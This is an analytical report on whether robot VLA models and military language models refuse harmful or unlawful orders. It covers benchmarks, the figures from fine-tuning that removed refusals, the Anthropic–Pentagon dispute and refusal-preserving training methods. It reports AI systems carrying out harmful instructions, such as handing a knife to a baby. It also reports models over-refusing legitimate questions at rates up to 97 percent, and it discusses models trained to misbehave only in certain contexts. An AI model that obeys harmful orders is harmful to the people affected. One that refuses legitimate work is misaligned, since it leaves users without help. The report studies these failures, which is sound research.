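All four models completed harmful tasks nearly as often as harmless ones, and the most skilful model completed harmful tasks most often. Completion of harmful tasks also rose during training. One such task was to drop something like a pill or a battery into a drinking glass. An early version of π0 completed it in 0 percent of runs and the final version in 34 percent, although every training demonstration between the two versions was harmless.

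The small gaps in success between the harmful tasks and their harmless twins are weak evidence of caution, because the harmful tasks involved combinations of objects that weren't in the demonstrations, and unfamiliar tasks are harder. All four models had their steepest relative drop in success on a task with an egg and a microwave, which is much less obviously dangerous than one with a knife near a baby. If the models had been responding to danger, the drop should have been steepest on the most obviously dangerous tasks.

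### Handing a knife to a baby

In the harmless version of the "hand baby" pair, the arm hands the baby something like a toy. In the harmful version, it hands over something dangerous, such as a knife. π0 attempted the task in every harmful run, committed in 94% and succeeded in 67%, so the success rate alone understates how often it tried to carry out the harmful instruction.

When π0 was instructed to hand a knife to a baby, 33 of 100 runs ended without harm. In 27 of those, the gripper or the knife had already reached the baby before the hand-over failed, perhaps because the arm had dropped the knife. The other 6 ended before that point, compared with 8 in 100 runs with harmless objects, so π0 did not stop early more often when the object was a knife. A tester who looked only at the outcome might therefore report a refusal rate of 33 percent by mistake.

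OpenVLA-OFT completed the harmful hand-over in 13 percent of runs, about a fifth of π0's rate. It also completed the harmless hand-over in only 13 percent of runs, so the lower rate doesn't show that it is safer.

A simple correction is to divide by what the robot can do. If s is the success rate on the harmless twin and u the rate on the harmful one, a naive test reports 1 − u as refusal, and a fairer one reports

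1 − u/s

The correction lowers the naive figure from 87 percent to zero (1 − 0.13/0.13) for OpenVLA-OFT and from 33 percent to about 6 percent (1 − 0.67/0.71) for π0. Even that 6 percent may not be refusal, because unfamiliar objects also lower u. If commit rates are used instead of success rates, the corrected figure for π0 falls slightly below zero.

The distinction between refusal and incapacity matters because a robot that refuses to hand over a knife could keep refusing as its motor skills improve, while one that tries and fails because it is clumsy becomes more dangerous.

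In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a separate set of 91 dangerous household scenes. They fine-tuned three VLAs on demonstrations without hazards and compared them with the released versions. "Harm" in the table means the robot created the dangerous configuration, such as a tissue box on a lit burner.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed, before | After | Harm in dangerous scenes, before | After |
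|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 16.7% | 1.1% | 11.0% |
| π0 | 0% | 33.3% | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| π0.5 | 19.4% | 38.9% | 19.0% | 34.6% |

Of eight VLAs, only the released OpenVLA ever held still in a dangerous scene. It did so in 4.4 percent of runs, but it also completed none of the harmless tasks. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), which defines holding still strictly, likewise reports that ten model families produced movement on every hazardous input.

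Chang and colleagues also tested a version of π0.5 trained for safety, which caused harm in 20.9 percent of dangerous runs, slightly more than the ordinary π0.5. That version came from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, who built a training set of 19,664 collision-free demonstrations and deliberately left out their tests of refusing malicious instructions. The training taught the arm to avoid collisions. A supplier could truthfully call such a robot safety-trained whether or not it declines harmful orders.

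### The same tasks on a real arm

Chen and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with π0 on a Franka Panda, a robot arm common in research. They used five groups of tasks and ran each instruction 100 times. A soft mannequin stood in for the baby, the power strip was unplugged and the cigarette was unlit. The table shows how often π0 completed each task after training on harmless demonstrations only, and again after the researchers added demonstrations of refusing.

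| Task | Harmless, before refusals added | Harmless, after | Harmful, before refusals added | Harmful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing something to the baby | 89% | 83% | 82% | 0% |
| Throwing away valuables | 42% | 35% | 41% | 0% |
| Getting rid of a cigarette | 37% | 55% | 33% | 0% |
| Putting something into an outlet | 33% | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29% | 31% | 17% | 1% |
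| Average | 46.0% | 47.4% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

Without the refusals, the arm did best at the hand-over, whether or not the object was dangerous. The gap between harmless and harmful instructions was widest for mixing cleaners, a long task in which the arm had many chances to drop something. The researchers warn that failing to finish such a task isn't evidence of refusal.

### Teaching a robot to decline

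A refusal in that experiment is a movement in which the arm approaches the work area as if to obey the harmful instruction, then returns to its resting position before the point of commitment. Software generated the demonstrations of these refusals, so nobody had to steer a robot toward a hazard to record them. The researchers mixed them in equal numbers with the harmless demonstrations.

On the real arm, harmful completions fell from 39.6 to 0.4 percent, while harmless ones stayed about the same. This looks like a nearly complete remedy, and the simulation results support it. In simulation, π0's success on harmful tasks fell from 33 to 4 percent and VLA-Adapter's from 22 to 1 percent, while success on harmless tasks barely changed. More importantly, π0's commit rate fell from 61 to 6 percent and VLA-Adapter's from 44 to 3 percent, so the robots were stopping early and not just failing at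 the last moment.

However, the remedy worked less well in the cases that need the most judgement. The remaining failures in simulation were mostly in pairs whose harmless and harmful versions look and sound alike, including the hand-over to the baby. An average failure rate of 4 percent over ten tasks could mean 40 percent on one task and none on the others. Obvious hazards, such as a socket or a lit stove, gave the model a clear cue. In the hand-over, the baby and the motion stay the same, and the harm depends on which object is going to whom. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on refusals can degenerate into matching surface patterns.

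The real arm's perfect score on the baby task is therefore a little puzzling. The real experiment had only five groups of tasks, and perhaps its objects were easier to tell apart. The refusals in the training data also came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so these results are much better evidence about hazards the robot was trained to refuse than about new ones.

### A second model as judge

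Chen and colleagues also tried using a separate VLM to stop the VLA. The judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, received the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned action, such as "insert" or "pour". It then allowed or rejected the action, and the software held the arm still after a rejection. The VLA's weights and behavior stayed the same, so a rejection was not a refusal by the VLA.

| Hazard | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases wrongly stopped |
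|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Injury to people | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

The judge gave a low risk score to an instruction to throw away valuables and let it through, which helps explain the zero for property. Throwing away a ring looks like throwing away rubbish if the judge has no information that somebody wants the ring back.

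The judge also relied heavily on the text of the instruction. In a test across all the categories, it caught 83 percent of harmful cases when given both the text and the image, with 14 percent false alarms. With only the text, it caught 92 percent, but false alarms rose to 25 percent. With only the image, it caught 24 percent. A judge like this would offer little protection on a drone whose instructions sound harmless and whose camera shows the only sign of trouble. It also took about three seconds to answer, so the system consulted it only occasionally and reused its last decision in between. But a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 60 metres in three seconds.

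### When only the reason changes

In HazardArena, the harm comes from the objects. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, kept the objects the same and varied only the reason given for a task. They paired five simple kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove, with either a harmless reason or a harmful one, such as wanting to burn a cat. The harmful reasons came in three strengths: implied, stated as a fact and announced outright.

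π0.5 ignored the reasons. It completed 97.1 percent of the tasks that had a harmless reason. With a harmful one it completed 95.4 percent when the harm was implied, 96.6 percent when it was stated and 95.4 percent when it was announced outright. Each figure rests on 175 runs.

OpenVLA-OFT completed none of its 560 runs, of which 420 gave a harmful reason and 140 a harmless one. A tester who had tried only the harmful reasons could have mistaken these failures for a perfect refusal rate.

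Karne and Balaji checked whether their software was at fault. OpenVLA-OFT completed the plain tasks in 19 of 20 runs and did equally well when they added 20 meaningless filler words. It succeeded in all 40 runs with a short harmless phrase added, and in 69 percent of runs with reworded instructions, close to the rate other researchers had published. It failed when the instruction contained a full sentence of explanation. Its fine-tuning had paired each task with a single fixed instruction and included no such explanations. Training it to handle longer instructions would probably remove this apparent safety without changing how the model treats harm.

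Separate text filters, which screen instructions before the robot acts, caught most of the explicitly harmful instructions but missed most of those where the harm was implied.

Karne and Balaji also trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless instructions, using the activations of each VLA and of the models it came from. They scored the probes by AUROC, which is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful instruction a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

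AUROC = P(score of harmful > score of harmless)

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The backbones scored almost 1.0 before robot training, and the table shows how far the score fell afterward.

| How the harm was expressed | Prismatic to OpenVLA-OFT | PaliGemma to π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied | −0.27 | −0.20 |
| Stated as a fact | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Announced outright | −0.14 | −0.03 |

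For harm stated as a fact, OpenVLA-OFT ended at 0.80 and π0.5 at 0.83, well above guessing. The paper gives several reasons for caution. The information may have moved to layers that weren't searched, or into a form that a linear probe can't detect. A classifier that only counted words scored between 0.97 and 1.00, so the probes may have picked up vocabulary more than any grasp of harm. Vocabulary alone can't explain the fall, though, because every model read the same text. Both VLAs had also been fine-tuned on this one simulated kitchen, so the fall may come from that narrow training rather than from robot training in general.

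The backbones probably had little or no safety training, and their near-perfect scores don't show that they would have refused anything. A model can learn the difference between burning a cat and warming a pan from ordinary text without learning to act on it.

### Lost, unused or never connected

One explanation for this obedience is that robot training erases what the backbone knew about harm. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) found that VLAs did markedly worse than their original VLMs on tasks that need general knowledge, though they kept simple physical and perceptual knowledge. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning left OpenVLA's attention spread across the image instead of focused on the object in the instruction. However, *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) found that the internal components of VLAs still carried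 recognisable meanings about as often as those of VLMs, even though VLAs output only movement.

Loss of knowledge can't fully explain why π0.5 obeyed, because it did so even where that knowledge was easiest to detect. When the harm was stated outright, the model's probe score had fallen by only 0.03, yet it completed 95.4 percent of the tasks. If the probe was detecting more than vocabulary, the model carried out those tasks despite having information about the harm.

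Vo and Phung (2026) also looked for unused knowledge inside VLAs, with weaker results. In *Beyond Behaviour*, they showed three VLAs videos of household accidents caused by robots. As each accident happened, activations changed more than usual in the parts of the model that handle images and language, and less so in the action head. The models' first movements were mostly toward the danger. But accidents also involve sudden motion, and when the researchers controlled for visual change, the effect in the image and language parts shrank to about a third of its original size. They also gave every model the same instruction, to complete the household task, and didn't compare its movements with those in calm scenes, so the arms might have moved the same way with no accident in view.

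The evidence that models fail to act on what they know about danger is stronger in general-purpose models that control robots without robot training, where fine-tuning can't be the cause. When Chang and colleagues asked twelve of these models whether instructions were risky, ten identified more than 87 percent of the dangerous ones. When the models controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70 percent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judged 95.6 percent of the instructions risky but refused 12.8 percent. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, models that put the can on the burner did not mention pressure or explosion in any of 174 runs, though the same models identified these hazards when asked in text.

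The explanation that fits VLAs best is that nothing connected their knowledge of harm to movement. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this without involving harm in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*. They gave six VLAs an empty instruction 200 times each, and the robot started moving every time. Five of the six completed a task nobody had requested in 30.5 to 94.0 percent of runs. Adding a sentence that told the robot not to move if it had no task didn't keep any of them still.

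Jang and colleagues trace this to the demonstrations, which include no examples of not moving. Some builders delete the moments when the robot stands still. So even a model that can identify a knife as dangerous has not learned to stop in response. This would also explain why adding refusals as movements worked so well for Chen and colleagues, at least on hazards with a clear cue. Jang and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a robot to hold still on empty and meaningless instructions. It no longer completed tasks when given those instructions, but it still started moving when an instruction described something impossible.

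Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may suppress safety knowledge, bypass it or fail to use it. They cite the judge's good results as a sign that VLMs have this knowledge. But the judge was a separate model with 32 billion parameters, so its results are poor evidence about whether π0's small backbone had it.

None of these experiments measured a backbone's refusals both before and after it was turned into a VLA, so they can't show how many refusals robot training erases. If the backbone had strong refusals, fine-tuning could weaken them, as it does in chat models, and the connection between refusals and movement would still be missing.

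### From kitchens to targets

In all the household tests, the harmful action is the wrong answer, so a robot that declined every task that might injure someone would get a perfect score. In a strike, harm may be the lawful purpose of the mission, and the right answer depends on who or what gets hit and whether the rules allow it. A paired test for targeting would have to keep the drone, the explosive and the flight path the same and change only the target, for example from an ammunition truck to an ambulance.

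Some of the evidence from household robots should carry over well to military robots. A model trained only on demonstrations of obedience has no examples of declining, whether the demonstrations show cups or trucks. Refusal and incapacity are also logically distinct in any machine, so a drone that flies at an ambulance and misses because of the wind hasn't refused. The percentages, however, come from robot arms at tables, mostly in simulation, and can't predict how often a military VLA would carry out an unlawful order.

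Harmful instructions may be harder for these models to recognize in targeting than in a kitchen, because a knife and a baby are both visible but the status of the people in a truck may not be. The closest household parallel is the judge's failure on property, where the harm also depended on a fact that the picture didn't show. Refusal training was least reliable when the twin examples looked alike, and a truck carrying soldiers can look just like one carrying civilians.

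The wording of orders may not help either. Including reasons in instructions did not change π0.5's behavior. If a military VLA behaved the same way, it would fly the same route whether the order gave a good reason, a terrible one or none. Well-documented orders might still make better training data, but they wouldn't make the vehicle check each new order.

Chang and colleagues tested scenes in which the instruction hid the danger and only the image showed it. Across the twelve general-purpose models, the refusal rate was 18.2 percent in those scenes, compared with 37.4 percent for the original instructions, which stated the harm in words. An onboard model faces much the same problem when it receives only a harmless-sounding part of an order.

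A targeting test could use HazardArena's commit measure. For a drone, the point of commitment might be the last moment it could still turn away. A tester would count every run in which the drone passed that point with an ambulance ahead, whether or not it hit the ambulance, and compare that count with the count from runs against a lawful target.

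## Military fine-tuning and the dispute over which refusals should remain

The only public measurements found so far of refusals before and after military fine-tuning come from EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds language models for military users and considers most of those refusals a defect. The models it tested answer questions in text and don't control machines, so the results can't show how a drone would respond to an order.

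### 221 questions from Army veterans

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that US Army veterans wrote without help from AI. One of them had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The company wanted realistic, common questions that a model might treat as unsafe, and the veterans wrote 221. The researchers tested 31 public models and three military models on these questions.

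A program first searched each response for phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm unable". If it found one, another language model classified the response by whether the tested model had refused for safety or policy reasons, deflected (by answering in generalities or changing the subject) or lacked the information. Blank responses had their own category. They probably came from screening software around the model, which a military customer could remove more easily than it could remove trained behaviour.

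The researchers had also tried a judge without the phrase search. It marked many complete answers as refusals, typically because the content triggered the judge's own safety training and it then misinterpreted the task. But the phrase search counts vague responses as answers if they contain none of the listed phrases, so the real deflection rates are probably higher than reported.

The table shows the results for nine of the 34 models, as percentages of the 221 questions. It omits responses that lacked information, which made up less than 1 percent in every row.

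| Model | Answered | Deflected | Blank | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 96.7 |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 25.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 33.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 41.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 83.3 |
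| Llama 4 Scout | 54.3 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 95.2 |

The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these rates don't measure how often models would refuse a soldier in daily use. The company describes every question as legitimate, but outsiders can't easily check because it has released only one of its three refusal datasets, and not this one.

### A model that kept its refusals

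According to *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), the model's developer built it by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records from military documentation and websites. The fine-tuned model matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on most of the developer's military tests. Its refusal rate barely changed, going from 97.0 to 96.7 percent, a difference of less than one question.

A rate that high could hide some weakening, since a tester would hardly notice if a model's probability of refusing a typical question fell from 99.9 to 97 percent. But FitzGerald and colleagues also used two larger sets of questions written by AI models, and the models refused less often on one of them, which makes a change easier to detect. On that set, 1,500 variations of the veterans' questions, gpt-oss-20b refused 78.5 percent and EdgeRunner 20B refused 77.4 percent, a difference small enough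 to be chance. On the other set, of 1,047 questions, both refused 95.3 percent. This fine-tuning seems to have left refusals almost unchanged.

This result is very different from those of the chat models that lost many of their refusals after a short run on Alpaca, and closer to those of most models trained on school maths. The data may explain this, because text from manuals teaches facts and terminology, and perhaps few of the records paired a question that gpt-oss-20b would have refused with a helpful answer. The company also found no significant loss on general tests, apart from school maths at one setting.

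Reasoning might also have helped. Because gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers, its refusals may depend less on the first few words of the answer. The two Grok rows suggest the same, since the model refused twice as often when it reasoned first. But all of this is guesswork from one fine-tuned model, and a planner trained on strike orders might not keep its refusals.

EdgeRunner Medium, a military model, refuses only 33.8 percent of the questions, but this low score alone is not evidence that fine-tuning eroded its safety training. The company built it from Mistral Small 3.2, a model with 24 billion parameters, and gives no score for the original, which may have refused just as few. DeepSeek R1 refused even fewer than EdgeRunner Medium without any of the company's training.

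The company then deliberately removed most of EdgeRunner 20B's refusals, and the altered version refused 29.0 percent of the veterans' questions.

### The case against civilian refusals

FitzGerald and colleagues argue that refusals designed for the public can endanger soldiers. Military work is violent by nature, soldiers often need information quickly, and they have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. For example, a bomb-disposal sergeant might ask where attackers usually hide a second device after planting the first. A refusal meant to keep this information from bombers would also keep it from the sergeant, who has to approach the bomb.

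The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes a similar problem outside the military. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. The incident supports the complaint about civilian refusals, but it also suggests that a developer can sometimes adjust a model for one customer without abandoning its safety training.

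A model also has less information than the commander whose order it refuses. It may lack the intelligence behind the order or the legal review, so its objection could be based on a mistaken view of the situation. Another argument concerns democratic control. The commander answers to a government and its courts, while a company that trains a refusal into a model makes part of the decision in advance, for operations it knows nothing about. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, told Anthropic in February 2026 that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

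EdgeRunner AI stands to gain commercially if armed forces decide that general-purpose models are inadequate. The paper recommends building military models from the ground up, with a goal of zero refusals. That commercial interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the 97 percent figure would be a serious problem for any army wanting to use gpt-oss-20b. It would also give the builder of a military robot a strong reason to want an unrestricted model, as Scout AI reportedly did for its planner.

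### What else might disappear

The opposing worry is that removing these refusals may also remove a model's caution about unlawful harm. FitzGerald and colleagues partly agree, writing in their impact statement that many safety behaviours should stay in military models and that developers should exclude only those that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission. However, the company tested the altered model's military knowledge and general ability, not the safety behaviours it wanted to keep. The model's score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, fell by a relative 13 percent, while its school maths was unaffected. TruthfulQA doesn't measure concern for civilians, but the drop suggests that the change affected more than refusals.

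Caution can also take forms other than refusal. In 2024 the AI company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 customised for US government users. Its website showed a hypothetical user asking which guided bombs a particular fighter jet could use to destroy a concrete building with little collateral damage. The model suggested three, the largest weighing 2,000 pounds. Munitions and targeting experts told The Intercept, an American news site, that the answer was poor and that the model should not have accepted the question as it stood. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs a weapons research firm, wanted to know what the building was, where it was and why the user had already chosen that type of bomb.

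Scale AI replied that the image was marketing and didn't represent what the deployed model produces, so the example is weak evidence about Defense Llama. But it does show what a count of refusals can miss. A good targeting officer would often respond to a bad question by asking another, and a model that learned to do the same might score worse on EdgeRunner's benchmark, because the judge could well record a deflection if the reply included a phrase like "I can't recommend a weapon until I know who is inside".

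Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, also told The Intercept that strike planning normally takes a team of experts who work toward a shared decision. Any of them can object, and soldiers have a legal duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. If a model takes over the work of several planners and never refuses, the process loses those chances to stop a mistake. Defenders of removing refusals can answer that the commander still has to approve the plan, but that argument is weaker when the software produces dozens of plans an hour and the commander has little time to examine each one.

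### Discussing violence and carrying out an unlawful order

Both sides use "refusal" for two different behaviours. One is declining to discuss violence, as when a model won't explain how a mine works. The other is declining to help with an unlawful act, such as an attack on people who have surrendered. The wording of a request doesn't reliably show whether the act is lawful. "What blast radius will kill everyone in the trench?" may be a lawful question about enemy troops. "Send the second drone to the van when it stops" sounds harmless, but it is an order to commit a war crime if the van is an ambulance doing its normal work.

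Let r_L be the share of lawful requests that a model refuses and r_U the share of unlawful ones. The model's ability to tell them apart is then

d = r_U − r_L

On the veterans' questions, gpt-oss-20b refuses 97.0 percent of lawful requests (r_L). Even if it refused every comparable unlawful request, the difference between the two rates (d) would be only 3 points. Its refusals on this type of question therefore depend on the subject and can hardly depend on lawfulness. An ideal military model would refuse almost no lawful requests (r_L near zero) and almost all unlawful ones (r_U near 100 percent).

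EdgeRunner's benchmark measures only r_L, the rate at which a model refuses lawful questions. For one of the machine-written sets, the company filtered out requests for illegal activities. The benchmark would give the same score to two models that each refuse 5 percent of lawful questions, even if one refused 90 percent of unlawful orders and the other refused 5 percent.

Lawful requests presumably far outnumber unlawful ones, so the refusal rate on lawful requests (r_L) has to be very low before refusals become tolerable. If 10 of 10,000 requests are unlawful, a model with a refusal rate of 90 percent on unlawful requests (r_U) and 1 percent on lawful ones refuses 9 unlawful requests and about 100 lawful ones, or 11 lawful for each unlawful. With r_L at 97 percent, it refuses about 9,690 lawful requests and is useless. Whether 11 to 1 is acceptable depends on what happens after a refusal.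 A refusal does little harm if an officer can review and override it in seconds, but many people could die if a drone abandons an attack on a missile launcher.

Researchers could apply HazardArena's paired design to written orders to test whether fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals of lawful orders while keeping its refusals of unlawful ones. For example, one order in a pair might be to attack a building whose occupants are firing, and the other to attack it after they have surrendered. Military lawyers would have to label the pairs and set aside those on which they disagreed. Each pair would appear in both blunt and bland wording, and the tester would score both the model's written replies and the commands it issues.

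The test would then compare the original model, the same model after ordinary military fine-tuning, and a version with its refusals removed. If r_L fell to nearly zero while r_U stayed high in situations unlike any in the training data, the two behaviours would be separable in that model. If both fell, removing the refusals would have removed the caution too. If r_U stayed high only when the order openly described a crime, the model would probably be reacting to vocabulary.

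Fine-tuned chat models kept an internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests after they stopped refusing, which is some reason for optimism. But those experiments didn't test whether the models distinguished lawful harm from unlawful harm. A model might represent an attack on an ammunition truck and an attack on an ambulance in much the same way, because both are harmful.

### Licences don't change the weights

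Until late 2024, Meta's terms of service prohibited military uses of Llama. On 4 November that year, the company announced that it would support such uses, and Scale AI's Defense Llama was one of the results. Scale AI said that its training data included military doctrine, international humanitarian law, and policies meant to match the Pentagon's guidelines for armed conflict. Such data can teach a model the rules of war, but it may not teach the model to refuse orders that break them.

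A developer's policy on military use is a poor guide to what its model will refuse. A licence governs what people may do with a model but does not change its weights. Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released after the policy change, still refused 42.7 percent of the veterans' questions. OpenAI dropped its own ban on military use in 2024, yet GPT-5.2 refused 95.2 percent. Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused only 33.5 percent and returned blanks for another 12.8 percent, although Anthropic later lost its Pentagon business over restrictions. These were the public versions, and models for military customers may behave differently.

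### The "any lawful use" policy

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. It requires "any lawful use" language in any contract through which the department buys AI services.

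On its face, the clause doesn't conflict with a model that declines unlawful orders, because the clause gives the department no right to use the model unlawfully. But a model that mistakenly refused a lawful strike would block a use the contract allows. The department also doesn't want a supplier's judgement of what is lawful to override its own.

Another sentence in the memorandum, quoted by Defense One (2026), deals more directly with training. It bars the department from using models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts". The sentence is about diversity programmes and "social ideology". An official could perhaps stretch it to cover a model that won't answer questions about weapons, but it would not naturally describe a refusal to attack an ambulance.

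### Anthropic's restrictions and Claude Gov

The department had already asked Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk.

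The two restrictions were contract terms, not refusals. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy for the military by technical means and could not see how the department used the model. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores, and Anthropic can't read those scores. If an officer had used Claude Gov to run an autonomous weapon in breach of the contract, only the model's training could have made it decline.

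It isn't clear what that training included. Anthropic's current constitution, published in January 2026, applies to its general-access models, which don't include Claude Gov. Anthropic may still have trained Claude Gov on some of the same material, or started from a model that had learned it. In its account of the facts, the court mentions alignment training for Claude in general and says that Claude Gov has some of the commercial version's protections. The court attributes the refusals in the CDC episode to the agency's use of the commercial version, which implies that Claude Gov refuses less. Research on the values of public Claude models, such as *Teaching Claude Why*, therefore can't establish what values a military Claude has.

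The lawsuits that followed dealt partly with the fear of hidden refusals. The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. That would require access to the deployed model, which Anthropic doesn't have. A deployed model also stays fixed until somebody replaces it. Anthropic said in a filing quoted by Law & Crime that the government had then argued instead that the company might secretly train limits into Claude before delivery and that the Pentagon's tests might miss them.

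Two courts reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August 2026 the court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and found no evidence that the company would sabotage its own model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on a designation under a different law, sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude so that it wouldn't perform authorised national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.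 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The technical part of the Pentagon's fear is plausible. Researchers have fine-tuned models that look well behaved in standard tests and misbehave only in a particular context, so a developer could presumably hide a refusal the same way. But this risk applies to every supplier's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude posed no more of it than other "black box" models. The appeals court's reasoning could discourage a developer from training a military model to decline unlawful orders, because a customer may see any refusal it didn't ask for as sabotage. A developer could reduce that risk by telling the customer exactly which orders the model should decline.

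### The other laboratories

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks in the same week that Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI says it rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's restrictions, which the Pentagon had rejected. Alan Rozenshtein, a legal scholar, told The Intercept (2026) that OpenAI might know that its limits are "fake", or might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon.

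The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that in two contract documents from the same negotiations, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to keep its model's refusals to a minimum. One used the phrase "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract doesn't include it. Both parties called the documents drafts, but The Intercept, which obtained them through a lawsuit, had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received is labeled a draft. Either way, they are evidence that the department wanted fewer refusals, but they don't show that it distinguished between refusals of lawful and unlawful requests.

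In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put technology from eight companies on classified networks. MeriTalk lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. One of the contractors said its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work away from Anthropic by September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes Michael as saying that users of Maven, a military data and targeting system, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both.

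Most of this work involves text and analysis, but some of it is moving toward robots. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that xAI entered a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI took a limited part, offering to turn spoken commands into digital instructions but not to control drones, integrate weapons or select targets. That limit may keep OpenAI's model from firing weapons, but the model would have much the same role as Fury's planner, where a refusal learned in chat is most likely to work.

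## Ways to keep or restore safety behaviour in an adapted robot

Even if an army and a developer agreed on which orders a robot should decline, the robot's builder would still have to preserve that behaviour during fine-tuning or restore it afterwards. Researchers have proposed remedies that apply during fine-tuning, after it, or while the robot is running. They have tested these on text models and household robots, mostly in simulation. None of the experiments below involved a weapon.

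### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

The simplest remedy is to mix refusals into the new training data, and a few can be enough. Ten safety examples restored the refusals of one fine-tuned Llama model. In HazardArena, training a robot on demonstrations of turning back nearly eliminated harmful actions around hazards like those it had practised on. But the examples have to take the same form as the robot's output. Training on refusals in words did nothing to stop a vision-language model from marking harmful targets. Even a model trained on a mixture that includes safety examples can misbehave in a format those examples didn't cover.

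SafeHold, a method from November 2026, builds the protection into the training formula. Tian and colleagues designed it for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on the company's own servers, sometimes with harmful data. Before training starts, the company picks eight harmful requests and writes a single two-sentence refusal that answers all of them. Each training step then minimises

L = L_data + 0.6 · L_anchor + 1.0 · L_path

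L_data is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. L_anchor compares the model's prediction for the first token of its answer with the original model's prediction, using the KL divergence and averaging over the eight requests:

L_anchor = (1/8) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the current prediction for request i and qᵢ is the original one. L_path is the average of −log p over every token of the prepared refusal, so it trains the model to finish refusing as well as to start.

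The researchers fine-tuned five text models on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The table shows the average over the five models for each method, including LiSA, an older method that alternates between training on the task and training on safety data.

| Version | Harmful coding requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 52.0% | 4.3% | 42.0% |
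| Fine-tuned without protection | 95.1% | 59.0% | 38.2% |
| Fine-tuned with LiSA | 47.4% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| Fine-tuned with SafeHold | 23.1% | 2.7% | 48.4% |

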